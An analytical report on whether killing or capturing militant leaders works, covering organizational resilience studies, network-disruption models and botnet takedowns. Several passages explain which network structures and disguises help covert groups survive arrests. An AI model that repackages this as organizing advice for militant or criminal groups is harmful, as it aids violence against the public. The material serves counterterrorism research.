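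Cartels have more reason than most militant groups to fight after losing a leader. A smuggling route makes money for whoever holds it, so there are always people inside and outside the cartel willing to kill for it. Militants who want to overthrow a government gain less from seizing a dead leader's position, and their rivals gain less from attacking them. The difference is one of degree, since the Haqqani network and al-Qaeda in Iraq also made money from crime. Mexico's experience is more relevant to militant groups that rely more on smuggling or extortion.

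## Why do some groups survive the loss of their leaders?

When a Mexican cartel loses its boss, his deputies may spend months fighting over his job. In 2004, Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor, Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi, within a month of each other, yet Hamas won the Palestinian legislative election less than two years later. *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan, 2014) explains such differences with a theory of organizational resilience, a group's ability to carry on after losing its leaders. Jordan expanded the theory in her 2019 book and tested it on 1,276 killings and arrests of leaders from about 180 groups between 1970 and 2016.

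### What makes a leader replaceable

Jordan argues that a group can replace its leader more easily if it has a bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that doesn't depend on him.

In a group with a bureaucracy, members have fixed duties and follow known rules. When the leader dies, they know who is next in line, and the people who handle money and recruits keep working in the meantime. Older and larger groups are more likely to have a bureaucracy, because one person can't supervise thousands of people.

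The Islamic State built its rules of succession after losing a leader. Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* introduces three reviews of Jordan's book. In one, Craig Whiteside, who studies the group, argues that Zarqawi's death in 2006 removed a controversial foreigner and pushed the group to decide what qualified a man to lead it. Its new political leader, Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, was a little-known Iraqi preacher with ties to the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi met the same requirements in 2010. Members owed obedience to whoever held the office, so the group depended less on having a famous leader.

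Popular support provides recruits, money, information and places to hide. People who believe in the cause usually keep helping after the leader dies, and some help more because they are angry. Groups can earn this support by running schools and clinics.

Ideology affects whether a group survives the loss of its leader, because somebody has to explain to members what they are fighting for. Jordan expects religious and separatist groups to cope well because the communities around them often share their beliefs. Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, the Islamic State's spokesman until an airstrike killed him in 2016, said that America would win only if it could remove the Koran from Muslims' hearts. Left-wing groups often depend more on their leader's version of the doctrine. Price gives the example of West Germany's Red Army Faction. After police jailed its leader, Andreas Baader, the next generation may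 have included better managers, but none controlled the group as he had.

The three advantages tend to come together. A popular group attracts recruits, a large membership needs administrators, and administrators can run the clinics that make the group popular. Hamas has all three, so its survival alone can't show which matters most.

### What Jordan found

In Jordan's earlier data on 298 removals, a group's age was the best predictor of whether it would collapse. Jordan (2011) reports in *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death* that groups under ten years old were the most vulnerable, while those over forty always withstood the loss. Groups with fewer than 100 members were also vulnerable, but removing leaders rarely ended groups with more than 500. Of the groups that lost leaders, 53 percent had fallen apart, compared with 70 percent of the groups that hadn't lost leaders, but long-lived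 groups had more chances to lose a leader.

With the larger dataset, Jordan found that losing leaders had no statistically significant effect on how long a group survived, whereas the earlier finding was that it prolonged a group's life. Groups that were larger, older, Islamist or separatist were less likely than others to fall apart or become less active after losing a leader, and the most active groups became even more active. Groups in richer or more autocratic countries declined more often. Removing the top leader reduced activity more than removing the people just below him.

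Jordan also found that Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as other groups to renew their attacks within a year of losing a leader. This is probably a ratio of odds. If it were a ratio of probabilities, at most 35 percent of the other groups could have renewed their attacks, even if every Islamist group did. That seems low, since most groups survive the loss of a leader. If it is a ratio of odds and half of the other groups renewed their attacks, about 74 percent of the Islamist groups did.

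Whiteside found a serious problem with Jordan's attack counts, which come from the Global Terrorism Database. The database lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements the group issued that year, and more than 90 percent of them claimed at least one attack. The database therefore can't show whether the group's attacks rose or fell after it lost Zarqawi that June. Whiteside still thinks Jordan's overall conclusion is right, and the missing attacks matter less for her finding about whether groups survive.

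### Why Price found something different

Price found no effect of group size on how long groups lasted or how they responded to losing a leader. He also found that religious groups were about 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist ones, but almost five times more likely to end after losing a leader. Jordan expects both religious and nationalist groups to be resilient.

Price's own counts suggest that the conflict is smaller than it looks. They show how many groups of each kind had ended by 2008:

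| Type of group | Ended, of those that lost a leader | Ended, of those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Fewer than 100 members | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100 to 999 members | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 members | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
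| More than 10,000 members | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Among groups that had lost a leader, fewer religious groups than nationalist ones had ended. These counts don't adjust for how long each group had existed, as Price's model does, but they are hard to reconcile with a fivefold difference in the other direction.

The most likely explanation is that the "five times" compares how much losing a leader raised each kind of group's risk of ending. Before losing a leader, a religious group had about 0.23 times the risk of a nationalist one. If the loss multiplied a religious group's risk by five times as much as a nationalist group's, the two risks would then be about equal, since 0.23 × 5 ≈ 1.15. Religious groups would be durable, as Jordan expects, but would lose that advantage when they lost their leader. She may be right that they usually survive, and Price may also be right that their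 leaders matter a great deal.

Price and Jordan also mean different things by "religious group". Price's theory draws on Aum Shinrikyo and the Solar Temple, sects whose leaders had invented complicated doctrines. The Solar Temple ceased to exist after its leader killed himself. Jordan's strongest results are about Islamist groups, whose members could find another preacher. Some groups, such as Hamas, are both nationalist and religious. Price had to give each group a single type, while Jordan's earlier data let a group count as both.

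Jordan's data average about seven killings or arrests per group. Megan Stewart, another reviewer, notes that most of them targeted just nine organizations. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates account for 288, and Hamas for 81. The toughest groups therefore appear most often in the data, while a small sect that collapses after its founder's arrest appears once.

Price's counts of groups by size seem closer to Jordan's findings than his conclusion does. Of the 37 groups with fewer than 100 members that lost a leader, only one was still active in 2008. Larger groups ended less often, but the rate does not fall steadily as size increases above 100 members. Price also counts a peace agreement as an ending, and a government is more likely to negotiate with an army of 10,000 than with a gang of 50. Large groups may therefore end about as often as small ones, but for different reasons.

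Jordan and Price both found that removing a leader has much less effect once a group is about twenty years old. Johnston, however, found signs that removing leaders may help governments more in older insurgencies, and suggested that the loss breaks the morale of long-time fighters. But Jordan points out that Johnston put all insurgencies over ten years old in one category, so his result could hide a drop in the effect after twenty years.

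### Strong groups or large insurgencies?

Stewart mainly objects that Jordan may have shown only that insurgencies outlast terrorist groups. An insurgency that holds territory has to collect taxes, settle disputes and run clinics, so it tends to be large, bureaucratic and, if it governs well, popular. In Iraq and Syria, the Islamic State ruled millions of people and had all of these features, but its members in Europe worked in small hidden cells that had none of them. If only groups with territory can develop what Jordan calls resilience, her theory does little to explain why some small clandestine groups survive and others don't.

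Jordan analyzed the largest and most active groups separately, which partly answers this objection. A better test would compare small groups without territory, some with written rules of succession and some without. But such groups hide their rules, and researchers would have trouble finding enough groups to compare.

Stewart also suggests that groups may become resilient because states keep killing their leaders. A group that expects to lose its leader has good reason to choose a successor in advance, and other groups can copy the arrangement. The Islamic State's rules after Zarqawi fit this idea well. If Stewart is right, Islamist groups cope better partly because they have had more practice at replacing leaders, and a government that starts targeting the leaders of another kind of group may find the first few operations easy but later ones much less useful.

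### The Shining Path after Guzmán

The Shining Path, a Maoist group that went to war with Peru's government in 1980, is a hard case for Jordan's theory. Its size and age should have protected it, but its ideology came from the way its leader, Abimael Guzmán, read Marx.

On September 12, 1992, police raided a house in Lima that operated as a dance studio and found Guzmán on the second floor. They also captured most of the group's central committee, and more than 6,000 rebels had surrendered by 1994, according to OODA Loop. A month after the raid, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Sendero File* (1992) reported that the arrest had changed the course of the war.

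Most accounts say that Shining Path collapsed after Guzmán's capture, but Jordan argues that it withstood the loss because it still had an organized structure and many supporters, and because its members had absorbed his ideas. In her account, it became vulnerable only later in the 1990s, after it had lost members and its structure had weakened, so the arrest of his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999 did much more damage. Jiménez Vigara likewise traces the faction that Ramírez led, the Red Path, from 1992 until his capture.

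Shining Path survived Guzmán's arrest, but with much smaller ambitions. Before the arrest, it had seriously threatened the government. In 1994, The Moscow Times' *Arrests Said to Cripple Troubled Shining Path* quoted a leader of the group as saying that it lacked people and especially weapons, and couldn't take power in the short term.

Jordan attributes Shining Path's final decline to the loss of its bureaucracy and popular support, but the 1992 raid removed most of the committee that ran the bureaucracy. If that raid started the decline, decapitation worked but took seven years. The raid can't have been the only cause, because Peru's government was also fighting the group under martial law throughout the country.

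After Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Shining Path, in 1992, his subordinates could still plan attacks, but none of them had the authority to say what the group's doctrine required. In 1993 Guzmán called from prison for a peace accord, and the group split over whether to obey. Óscar Ramírez led the members who wanted to keep fighting for Guzmán's ideas, but he had to do so against Guzmán's stated wishes.

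### Hamas after Yassin

Hamas had less trouble replacing Yassin, although no successor could match his standing as founder and spiritual leader. Local networks could carry on without him, a hierarchy could choose his replacement, and the group's schools, mosques and charities continued to win supporters. Hamas also didn't depend on him to interpret its doctrine, because both Islam and the wish for a Palestinian state were much older than the group.

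Jordan writes that the killings of Hamas leaders in 2004 and earlier years caused outrage and increased support for the group. The number of Hamas attacks rose over time, though each may have killed fewer people. The group's 2006 election win is weaker evidence of a backlash, because voters were also tired of corruption in Fatah, the ruling party. Israel had also just withdrawn its settlers and soldiers from Gaza, which Hamas could present as a victory.

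### Losing a leader and losing a war

Jordan predicted in her 2019 book that if Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, the Islamic State should easily choose a successor and recover quickly. He died that October. The group named a successor within days, and Whiteside notes that none of its provinces abroad broke away. But it did not regain the territory it had lost before his death, so Jordan was right about the succession but overestimated the group's recovery.

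Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shia group in Lebanon, has lost its leader twice, under very different conditions. The first time was in 1992, when Israel killed Abbas Musawi. Hezbollah kept its fighters, weapons and Iran's support. Under his successor, Hassan Nasrallah, it became the most powerful armed group in the region and fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006.

In September 2024 Israel killed Nasrallah, and days later it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor. During the war it killed nearly all of Nasrallah's deputies, wounded many Hezbollah members by detonating their pagers, and bombed the group's missile stores. Naim Qassem, a longtime deputy who survived, took over about a month after Nasrallah's death, and Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November. In December, rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad of Syria, which had been Iran's main supply route to the group.

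Hezbollah survived, as Jordan's theory predicts. It fired missiles and drones at Israel again within days of the start of the war with Iran in February 2026. But survival is a low standard for a group that could once deter Israel. Nasrallah's successor, Qassem, lacked his popularity and his 32 years of experience in the job, which may have hurt the group. The loss of its weapons, experienced commanders and supply route probably hurt it more, since the group grew stronger after losing only its leader in 1992.

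Hamas suffered a similar combination of losses. Israel killed its political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in July 2024. His successor, Yahya Sinwar, had led the planning of the October 7, 2023, attack on Israel. Israeli soldiers came across him by chance in October 2024 and killed him. Hamas then relied on a committee instead of naming a single replacement. In May 2026 Israel killed Izz al-Din al-Haddad, the head of the group's military wing, and within about two weeks killed his replacement, Mohammed Odeh.

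By then, nearly all the planners of the October 7 attack were dead, but Hamas had not agreed to disarm. It could evidently still find men willing to serve as commanders, though one who is killed within two weeks has little time to lead. Hamas had also lost thousands of fighters and control of much of Gaza, which would have weakened it even if Sinwar had lived. Inflicting those losses required a ground war that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians, a very different undertaking from a campaign against leaders.

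Colin Clarke, a reviewer in Tankel's collection, argues that terrorist groups are more likely to survive the loss of even a charismatic leader than the loss of their supplies. Hezbollah's experience is consistent with this, though it lost both its leader and its supplies within a few months. A foreign sponsor can also make up for a lack of local support, which Jordan's theory counts as a weakness, because a sponsored group depends less on local people for money and weapons. Price found that groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end than groups without them.

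### Capture or killing?

Capturing a leader lets the state question him and denies his followers a martyr. It can also humiliate the group, as when Peru showed Guzmán to the press in a cage twelve days after his arrest. Price cites Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of how terrorist campaigns end, who argues that imprisoning a leader demonstrates the authority of the law. Those who favor killing reply that it frightens possible successors. Killing is also permanent, whereas a prisoner can be released. Israel released Sinwar in a prisoner exchange in 2011, after he had spent 22 years in its prisons.

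Price tested whether the method of removing a leader affected how soon groups ended, and got different rankings from different models. When he considered only the first leader each group lost, killing him raised the group's risk of ending by the least, and capturing and later killing him raised it by the most. When he assumed that each removal's effect lasted until the next removal, capturing a leader raised the risk by the most, and capturing and later killing him raised it by the least. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the data may be too thin to reveal a real difference, so the results don't prove that the methods work equally well.

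The leader's rank may matter. In Jordan's early data, killing top leaders was more effective than arresting them, but the Wilson Quarterly reports that arrests were more effective for second-tier leaders. It suggests that prisoners provide intelligence and that arrest leaves the group without a martyr to unite it. The intelligence explanation fits better, because if martyrdom were the main problem, arrest should have the greatest advantage for top leaders, who are the most famous. A deputy may know more than his leader about safe houses, couriers and the next attack.

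A captured leader, unlike a dead one, can also tell his followers to stop fighting. Guzmán's call for peace divided the Shining Path, and some of his followers kept fighting for years. In 2025 Abdullah Öcalan, who had been in a Turkish prison for 26 years, called on the PKK to disband, and the group announced that it would. Such appeals work only if members still respect the prisoner and believe he is speaking freely.

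Clarke adds that a government that has found a leader can leave him in place and watch him. His visitors and messages may reveal more of the network than a raid would. The government must then accept responsibility for any attack he organizes while it watches.

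## Who in a network matters most: the leader, the middle ranks or the connectors?

Analysts can use surveillance of a leader and his visitors to draw a network, with a point for each person and a link between any two who are in contact. They can then calculate whose arrest would do most to stop the others from reaching each other. That person is often not the leader. Bin Laden, for example, was linked to the outside world only through his courier.

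### Two networks of ten people

Analysts usually measure a person's place in a network in two ways. His degree is the number of people he is directly linked to. His betweenness is how often he lies on the shortest route between two other people. For person *i*,

betweenness of *i* = sum, over all pairs *s* and *t*, of *σ*ₛₜ(*i*) / *σ*ₛₜ

Here *σ*ₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between *s* and *t*, and *σ*ₛₜ(*i*) is the number that pass through *i*. A pair who can reach each other only through *i* adds 1 to *i*'s score. A pair with two shortest routes, one of them through *i*, adds a half.

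The usual measure of damage is the largest connected component, the biggest set of people who can all reach one another, directly or through others. Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, use it as a share of its original size:

*ρ* = largest component after the removals / largest component before

Suppose ten people form a star, in which one hub is in contact with nine others who have no contact with each other. In a second network of ten, the leader deals only with a courier, who also deals with the heads of two cells. The four people in each cell, including its head, all know one another. Removing one person from either network leaves nine people, or 36 pairs.

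| Person removed | Degree | Betweenness | Largest component left | Pairs still able to reach each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: the hub | 9 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Star: anyone else | 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Cells: the leader | 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Cells: an ordinary member | 3 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Cells: a cell head | 4 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Cells: the courier | 3 | 24 | 4 | 12 |

In the star, the hub ranks first by either measure, and removing him leaves nobody able to reach anyone else. In the cell network, the choice of whom to arrest depends on the rule. Arresting the leader leaves the other nine in touch. The person with the most links is a cell head, and arresting him halves the number of connected pairs. The person with the highest betweenness is the courier. He has no more links than an ordinary member, but arresting him leaves only a third of the pairs connected and a *ρ* of 0.4.

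The table measures only communication. If one of the ordinary members is the only bomb-maker, arresting him could harm the group more than arresting the courier, even though his betweenness is zero.

### Random losses and aimed attacks

Real networks often have a few members with a great many links and a large majority with few. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared a computer-generated hub network of this kind with an even network, in which every point had roughly the same number of links. Each had 10,000 points and 20,000 links. Removing the best-connected 5 percent of points from the hub network doubled the average distance between those remaining, while removing 5 percent at random did not change it. When the best-connected points were removed first, the hub network broke apart after losing about 18 percent of its points, and the even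 network after losing about 28 percent.

In a star network of ten people, nine are linked only through a central hub. A random arrest therefore has a nine in ten chance of taking someone at the edge, whose loss cuts off no one else, while an arrest aimed at the hub disconnects everyone who remains.

This advantage depends on knowing who the hubs are and being able to reach them. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a child-abuse ring on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' locations. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) found that the arrests damaged the network about as much as removing users at random would have. Breaking it up completely would have required targeting about 60 percent of its core users.

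Hubs may not be the best targets for a small operation. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on a darknet drug market with 7,295 users. Removing hubs worked well in large attacks, but when an attack affected only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users deterred more sales.

Choosing several targets at once is also much harder than ranking people one by one. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people out of 100. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal* describes the task as finding the smallest set of removals that most shrinks the largest connected group. It notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method for solving it exactly stays fast as networks grow. Most programs therefore take shortcuts, such as removing the highest-ranked person, recalculating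 the rankings and repeating.

### When the members reorganize

*The topology of covert conflict*, by Nagaraja and Anderson, models a contest of many rounds instead of a single attack. It starts with a hub network of 400 members. In each round the attacker removes ten members, ten recruits join, and the members may rearrange their links. The network never shrinks, but it can break into pieces. The attacker sees the whole network, but members know only their own part, so pieces that lose touch can't find each other again.

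At first the attacker removed the ten best-connected members each round. Recruitment alone hardly slowed the attacker. The network broke up in two rounds with no recruits, three when recruits linked to members at random, and four when recruits preferred well-connected members.

Nagaraja and Anderson then let any member with too many links divide them among several people. When these people formed a ring, the network collapsed after about 12 rounds. When they formed a clique, with everyone linked to everyone else, a few members dropped off each round but the rest stayed connected.

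The attacker then targeted the members with the highest betweenness instead of the highest degree. Rings failed about as quickly as before. The network of cliques kept nearly all its members connected until round 14, then suddenly split, and its largest component settled at about 200 members. Bigger cliques held up better, with the largest component settling at about 150 members when each clique had eight people and almost 300 when each had 20.

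The defense that lasted longest combined delegation with cliques. In delegation, a well-connected member introduces two of his contacts to each other and then drops one of them, as a leader might after putting a donor in touch with a young militant. Delegation works so slowly that members had to begin well before the first attack, and on its own it only postponed the breakup to about round 14. Members who also formed cliques once the attacks began kept a larger component connected for longer.

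In the model, an attacker facing cliques would have removed 130 people by the end of round 13 with little visible effect. The routes between members had been getting longer all along, so messages would have passed through more people, but he would have had to measure the routes to know he was making progress. Task Force 714's team leaders similarly believed they were winning in Iraq months before violence fell. The model can't be used to check whether they were right, because it measures who can reach whom, not how many attacks the group carries out. It also assumes that every recruit is as good as the person he replaces.

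Cliques have another weakness that the model leaves out, which is that a prisoner can name everyone he knows. Gutfraind (2010), in *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks*, assumed that each of a prisoner's contacts has a fixed probability of being captured as a result. If that probability is 0.2, the first capture in a clique of 20 leads directly to 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 more on average, compared with 1.4 in a clique of eight. The cliques that best withstood Nagaraja and Anderson's attacker would therefore be the most vulnerable if prisoners talked.

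Gutfraind scored networks on how many members escape such a cascade and how easily members can communicate. When he gave the two goals nearly equal weight, the best design was a set of linked star-shaped cells, in which ordinary members know their cell's head but mostly not each other. He also scored the networks behind the September 11 attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings, using maps drawn from press reports. Both did well when the probability of the cascade spreading from one member to another was below about 0.2, but their scores fell quickly above that level.

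The two models lead to opposite recommendations about network structure because they assume different methods of attack. Nagaraja and Anderson's attacker picks targets from a map of the network, so the network is safer if no single person holds it together. Gutfraind's attacker follows leads from one prisoner to the next, which does less damage if each member knows few others. US forces in Iraq used both methods, so al-Qaeda in Iraq would have had no structure that was safe against both.

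Members can also repair a break by forming new links. In the cell network, only 12 pairs of people can still reach each other after the courier's arrest. If a member of one cell gets back in touch with an old schoolmate in another, eight people are connected again and the number of pairs rises to 28.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, built this kind of repair into a model fitted to Dutch police intelligence on criminal groups. Their simulated criminals decide whether to keep offending and whom to deal with. Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective strategies, but the benefit faded as the others adapted, and failed interventions often led to a temporary surge in crime. The figures come from a drug trade in which the rewards are high and the risks low, so militants may recover more slowly.

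Acting quickly could limit such repairs. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a study of criminal intelligence files, points out that a fixed map of a network is a fair guide if the police make their next arrests before the network has reorganized. By that standard, such a map would have been a far better guide for Task Force 714, which carried out 300 raids a month, than for US forces in Yemen, which needed months or years to act on a target.

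### Preventing a succession

Breaking a network into pieces is not the only possible aim. Al-Qaeda in Iraq replaced Zarqawi in about a week, and Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues (2012), in *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks*, asked how to make such a replacement harder. They use a score for the whole network, called degree centralization:

*C* = sum over everyone of (*d*\* − *d*ᵢ) / ((*N* − 1)(*N* − 2))

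*N* is the number of people, *d*ᵢ is each person's degree and *d*\* is the highest degree. A star has a *C* of 1, and a network in which everybody has the same degree has a *C* of 0. Callahan and colleagues assume that a low *C* means many people could take over. They would first arrest the people whose removal raises *C* the most, one at a time, and strike the leader only when the network has come to depend on him. Their program can skip anyone the police can't or shouldn't arrest, such as an informant.

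They tested the program on five terrorist networks of 17 to 135 people. Removing at most 12 percent of the members raised *C* by 17 to 45 percent. Removing the most central people instead tended to lower *C*, which by their reasoning would make it easier for the network to find its next leader.

This aim can conflict with breaking up the network. The ten-person cell network has a *C* of 0.14. Arresting the courier is the best way to split the network, but it lowers *C* to 0.05. Arresting a cell head raises *C* to 0.25 because the other cell head then stands out.

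The study never simulates a succession, so it's unclear whether a higher score prevents one. The score also treats the person with the most links as the leader, but the leader of the cell network has only one link. And the changes may be too small to matter. The smallest of the five networks, the group of 17 behind the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Tanzania, became a true star only after the program had removed 11 members. If police had already caught that many, who took over next would probably matter little.

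### Drawing out a hidden leader

Martonosi, Altner and colleagues (2011), in *A New Framework for Network Disruption*, start from a leader whom nobody can find. They propose arresting more accessible members so that messages have to pass through him, which gives the hunters more to intercept. They measure this with his load:

load of *k* = *Z*(with *k*) − *Z*(without *k*)

*Z* is the number of separate routes between all pairs of other people, where two routes are separate if they share no link. The load is therefore the number of routes that exist only because of *k*, and the program searches for the arrests that maximize this load.

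In each of 1,104 computer-generated networks of 100 people, there was at least one person whose removal raised the leader's load. But only one to three people in a typical network were good choices, and removing somebody at random usually lowered the load. The best single removal typically raised the load by 130 percent in one type of network, but by only 1 percent in networks that combine hubs with tight clusters. Martonosi and colleagues think this second type may resemble the jihadist network that included al-Qaeda, but they did not run the program on data from a real terrorist group.

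This method would not have worked on bin Laden. As Martonosi and colleagues acknowledge, a man whose only link is to his courier never passes messages between other people, so no arrest can increase the traffic through him. The leader of the cell network is in the same position.

The load also leaves out messages that the leader himself sends or receives. If arrests removed his planners and he had to give their orders himself, he might become much easier to find while his load stayed at zero. The method would probably work more like this in practice, but these simulations don't test it.

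### Middle managers and bomb-makers

The practical case for targeting the middle ranks is based more on their skills than on their position. An essay in Lawfare argues that steadily removing specialized mid-level people could degrade a group that can't cope with their continuous loss. But in a 2009 study quoted by AlterNet's *WikiLeaks* (2014), the CIA judged that the Taliban and al-Qaeda could probably replace lost leaders, "especially at the middle level".

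The replacements may be less capable, however. In *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, Loidolt reviewed captured letters between senior al-Qaeda figures and found that the strikes in Pakistan had lowered the quality of the group's personnel, reduced its communications and driven it from its refuge in the tribal areas. Some of these effects were incomplete, and they took years of sustained pressure. Al-Qaeda's leaders had no obvious reason to exaggerate such losses to each other, so the letters are better evidence than the claims of the people who ordered the strikes.

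In *The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?*, Klein (2022) reviews earlier research and reports that the quality of a group's attacks falls most noticeably after the deaths of mid-level leaders. Klein suggests that losing bomb-makers and other skilled members makes the fall steeper. Groups may then turn from bombs to guns, which need less expertise. The number of attacks can still rise, as it did after the four killings in Afghanistan that Wilner studied.

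Klein's own figures are about a top leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Under him, the Islamic State used explosives in 65.5 percent of its attacks in Iraq and Syria, and 10 percent were suicide attacks. In the two months after his death, those shares fell to 37.1 percent and 1.6 percent.

That last figure is one suicide attack out of 62. At the old rate, the chance of so few would have been about 1 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison period begins in 2013 and includes the years when the group ruled cities and could run bomb factories. Klein found that attacks caused far fewer casualties after al-Baghdadi's death than during his whole time as leader, but the difference disappeared when he compared them only with attacks from 2018 and 2019. The fall in suicide attacks may also be partly due to the group's earlier loss of those cities.

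Jordan found that removing the top leader reduced a group's activity more than removing the people just below him, which seems to weaken the case for targeting specialists. But a deputy is not necessarily a specialist, and counts of active groups or attacks don't show whether a group's bombs still work. Task Force 714 came closest to measuring the effect of losing specialists when it tracked how long bomb-making units in Iraq took to recover from raids, but its records are secret. Until somebody publishes such data, the case for targeting specialists rests mostly on the reasonable assumption that people with skills that take years to learn are slow to replace.

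### Does structure change the effect?

If the models are right, the effect of losing a leader should depend on the shape of the group. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, tested this on 249 groups that had attempted at least ten attacks between 1970 and 2007. They sorted the groups into four structures:

- **Market:** a highly decentralized movement with no formal leadership, such as the Earth Liberation Front.
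- **All-channel:** a flat group whose members are closely linked, such as the Weather Underground.
- **Hub and spoke:** clear leaders, but local commanders who make many of the decisions, as in al-Qaeda.
- **Bureaucracy:** a structure like an army's, such as that of the Palestine Liberation Organization.

Losing leaders had no reliable effect on whether a group ended, whatever its structure. The one significant result, for all-channel groups that had a senior commander captured, came entirely from the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, which ceased its activities in 2006.

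Market, hub-and-spoke and bureaucratic groups all carried out fewer attacks after some kinds of loss. Hub-and-spoke groups also carried out fewer attacks on well-defended targets after losing leaders or senior commanders, which fits the idea that their commanders matter. These findings come from a preliminary draft in which Rowlands and Kilberg made a great many comparisons, mostly simple ones between the years before and after a loss, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

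In their data, leadership losses aside, the two decentralized types were nearly five percentage points more likely to end in any given year than the two centralized ones, a large gap when the average chance was 4.5 percent. This is the most awkward result for the models, in which centralized networks are the fragile ones. One likely reason is that in a bureaucracy, unlike a star network, somebody else inherits the links of the person at the center when he dies, as Jordan's theory predicts. The gap may also arise because successful groups grow large enough to need a bureaucracy.

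### What the map leaves out

Most of these models assume that the whole network is known, but police know only what they have observed. Suppose that in the cell network they never notice the courier meeting the head of the second cell, so that cell looks like a separate group. The courier appears to have two links and a betweenness of 4, while the head of the first cell has four links and a betweenness of 6. Under both rules, the police would therefore arrest the cell head. They would expect his arrest to leave ten pairs able to reach each other, but it would leave 18. Arresting the courier would have left 12.

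Of the 15 links in that network, only the courier's two links to the cell heads are important enough that missing one can remove him from the top of the betweenness ranking. But a careful courier would take the most trouble to hide his meetings with the cell heads.

Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, found a similar pattern in maps of four real networks: a London gang, an Italian mafia, a New York cocaine ring and the Madrid bombers. They deleted people from the maps at random, ranked those who remained by nine different methods and measured how well removing people in that order broke up the network. Leaving out 20 percent of the people, only three or four in the Madrid network of 17, could severely weaken even the best methods. Wrong links mattered much less, unless the police had wrong information about a large share of the members.

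The more centralized networks, the cocaine ring and the Madrid network, remained easier to break even when data were missing. The police would have needed a nearly complete map of the gang or the mafia to dismantle it. Yeung and colleagues also found that centralized networks become harder to break when their leaders disguise their position.

Random deletion probably understates the problem, because the people missing from a real police file are the ones who stay off the telephone and meet few others. The method of surveillance matters too. The Sicilian Mafia data that Darmadi and colleagues used, which cover only known offenders, include one map based on meetings and another based on phone calls. The meetings map has 95 people and 249 links, while the phone map has 94 people and only 120 links. Three people dominate the phone map, and police who relied on wiretaps alone might have taken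 them for the center of the whole organization.

In *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, Dogan, Prestwich and O'Sullivan (2026) had two programs learn by playing against each other on nine networks modeled on extremist groups. One tried to spread the group's influence and the other to disrupt it, and each saw only part of the network. More removals generally did more damage, but in several networks the gains shrank as the number of removals grew, and for some groups a medium number disrupted communication as much as the maximum did. How much each extra removal achieved depended on the network's structure, which police with an incomplete map know only in part.

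## What happens when police take down an online criminal network?

A takedown is a police or company operation that seizes or disables an online criminal network's machines and accounts. Most of the networks that researchers have followed came back afterwards, some within hours, but a few came back much weaker. Researchers can count attacks, website visits and payments before and after a takedown, whereas nobody outside the military can check how long a bomb-making cell in Iraq took to recover from a raid. Takedowns are the best available evidence on hunting networks made partly of software.

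### How a botnet is controlled

A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Malicious software, or malware, on each computer runs the operator's commands to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic, usually without the owner's knowledge.

In a central design, every infected computer receives instructions from the operator's command servers. This is a star network with the servers at the hub. If police take over all the servers at once, the operator loses control of every computer in the botnet, even though the malware is still on them. Operators therefore rent spare servers in several countries. If the police miss one, the operator may be able to use it to direct the computers to new servers.

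A peer-to-peer botnet has no central hub, because the infected computers pass orders to one another. Sality, which had been running since 2003, worked this way until August 31, 2026. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* explains how the security company CrowdStrike and its partners broke it up. Each infected computer kept a list of "super peers", machines that anyone on the internet could reach and that relayed messages. CrowdStrike added false entries to these lists until more than 15,000 infected computers lost contact with each other and with the operator. Police in four countries also seized web addresses from which the computers could have fetched new malware.

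A peer-to-peer design therefore makes a takedown harder but not impossible. The design is probably only part of the reason Sality lasted 23 years. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator's main scheme in recent years, which diverted cryptocurrency payments, brought in at least $150,000, so police had larger thefts to pursue. The botnet had also shrunk long before the takedown. Europol, the EU's police agency, says the botnet once gave its operator access to up to a million machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026).

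### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later turned to breaking into computers and selling access to other criminals. Victims opened a Word document sent by email and clicked a button that let hidden code run. Buyers could then install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

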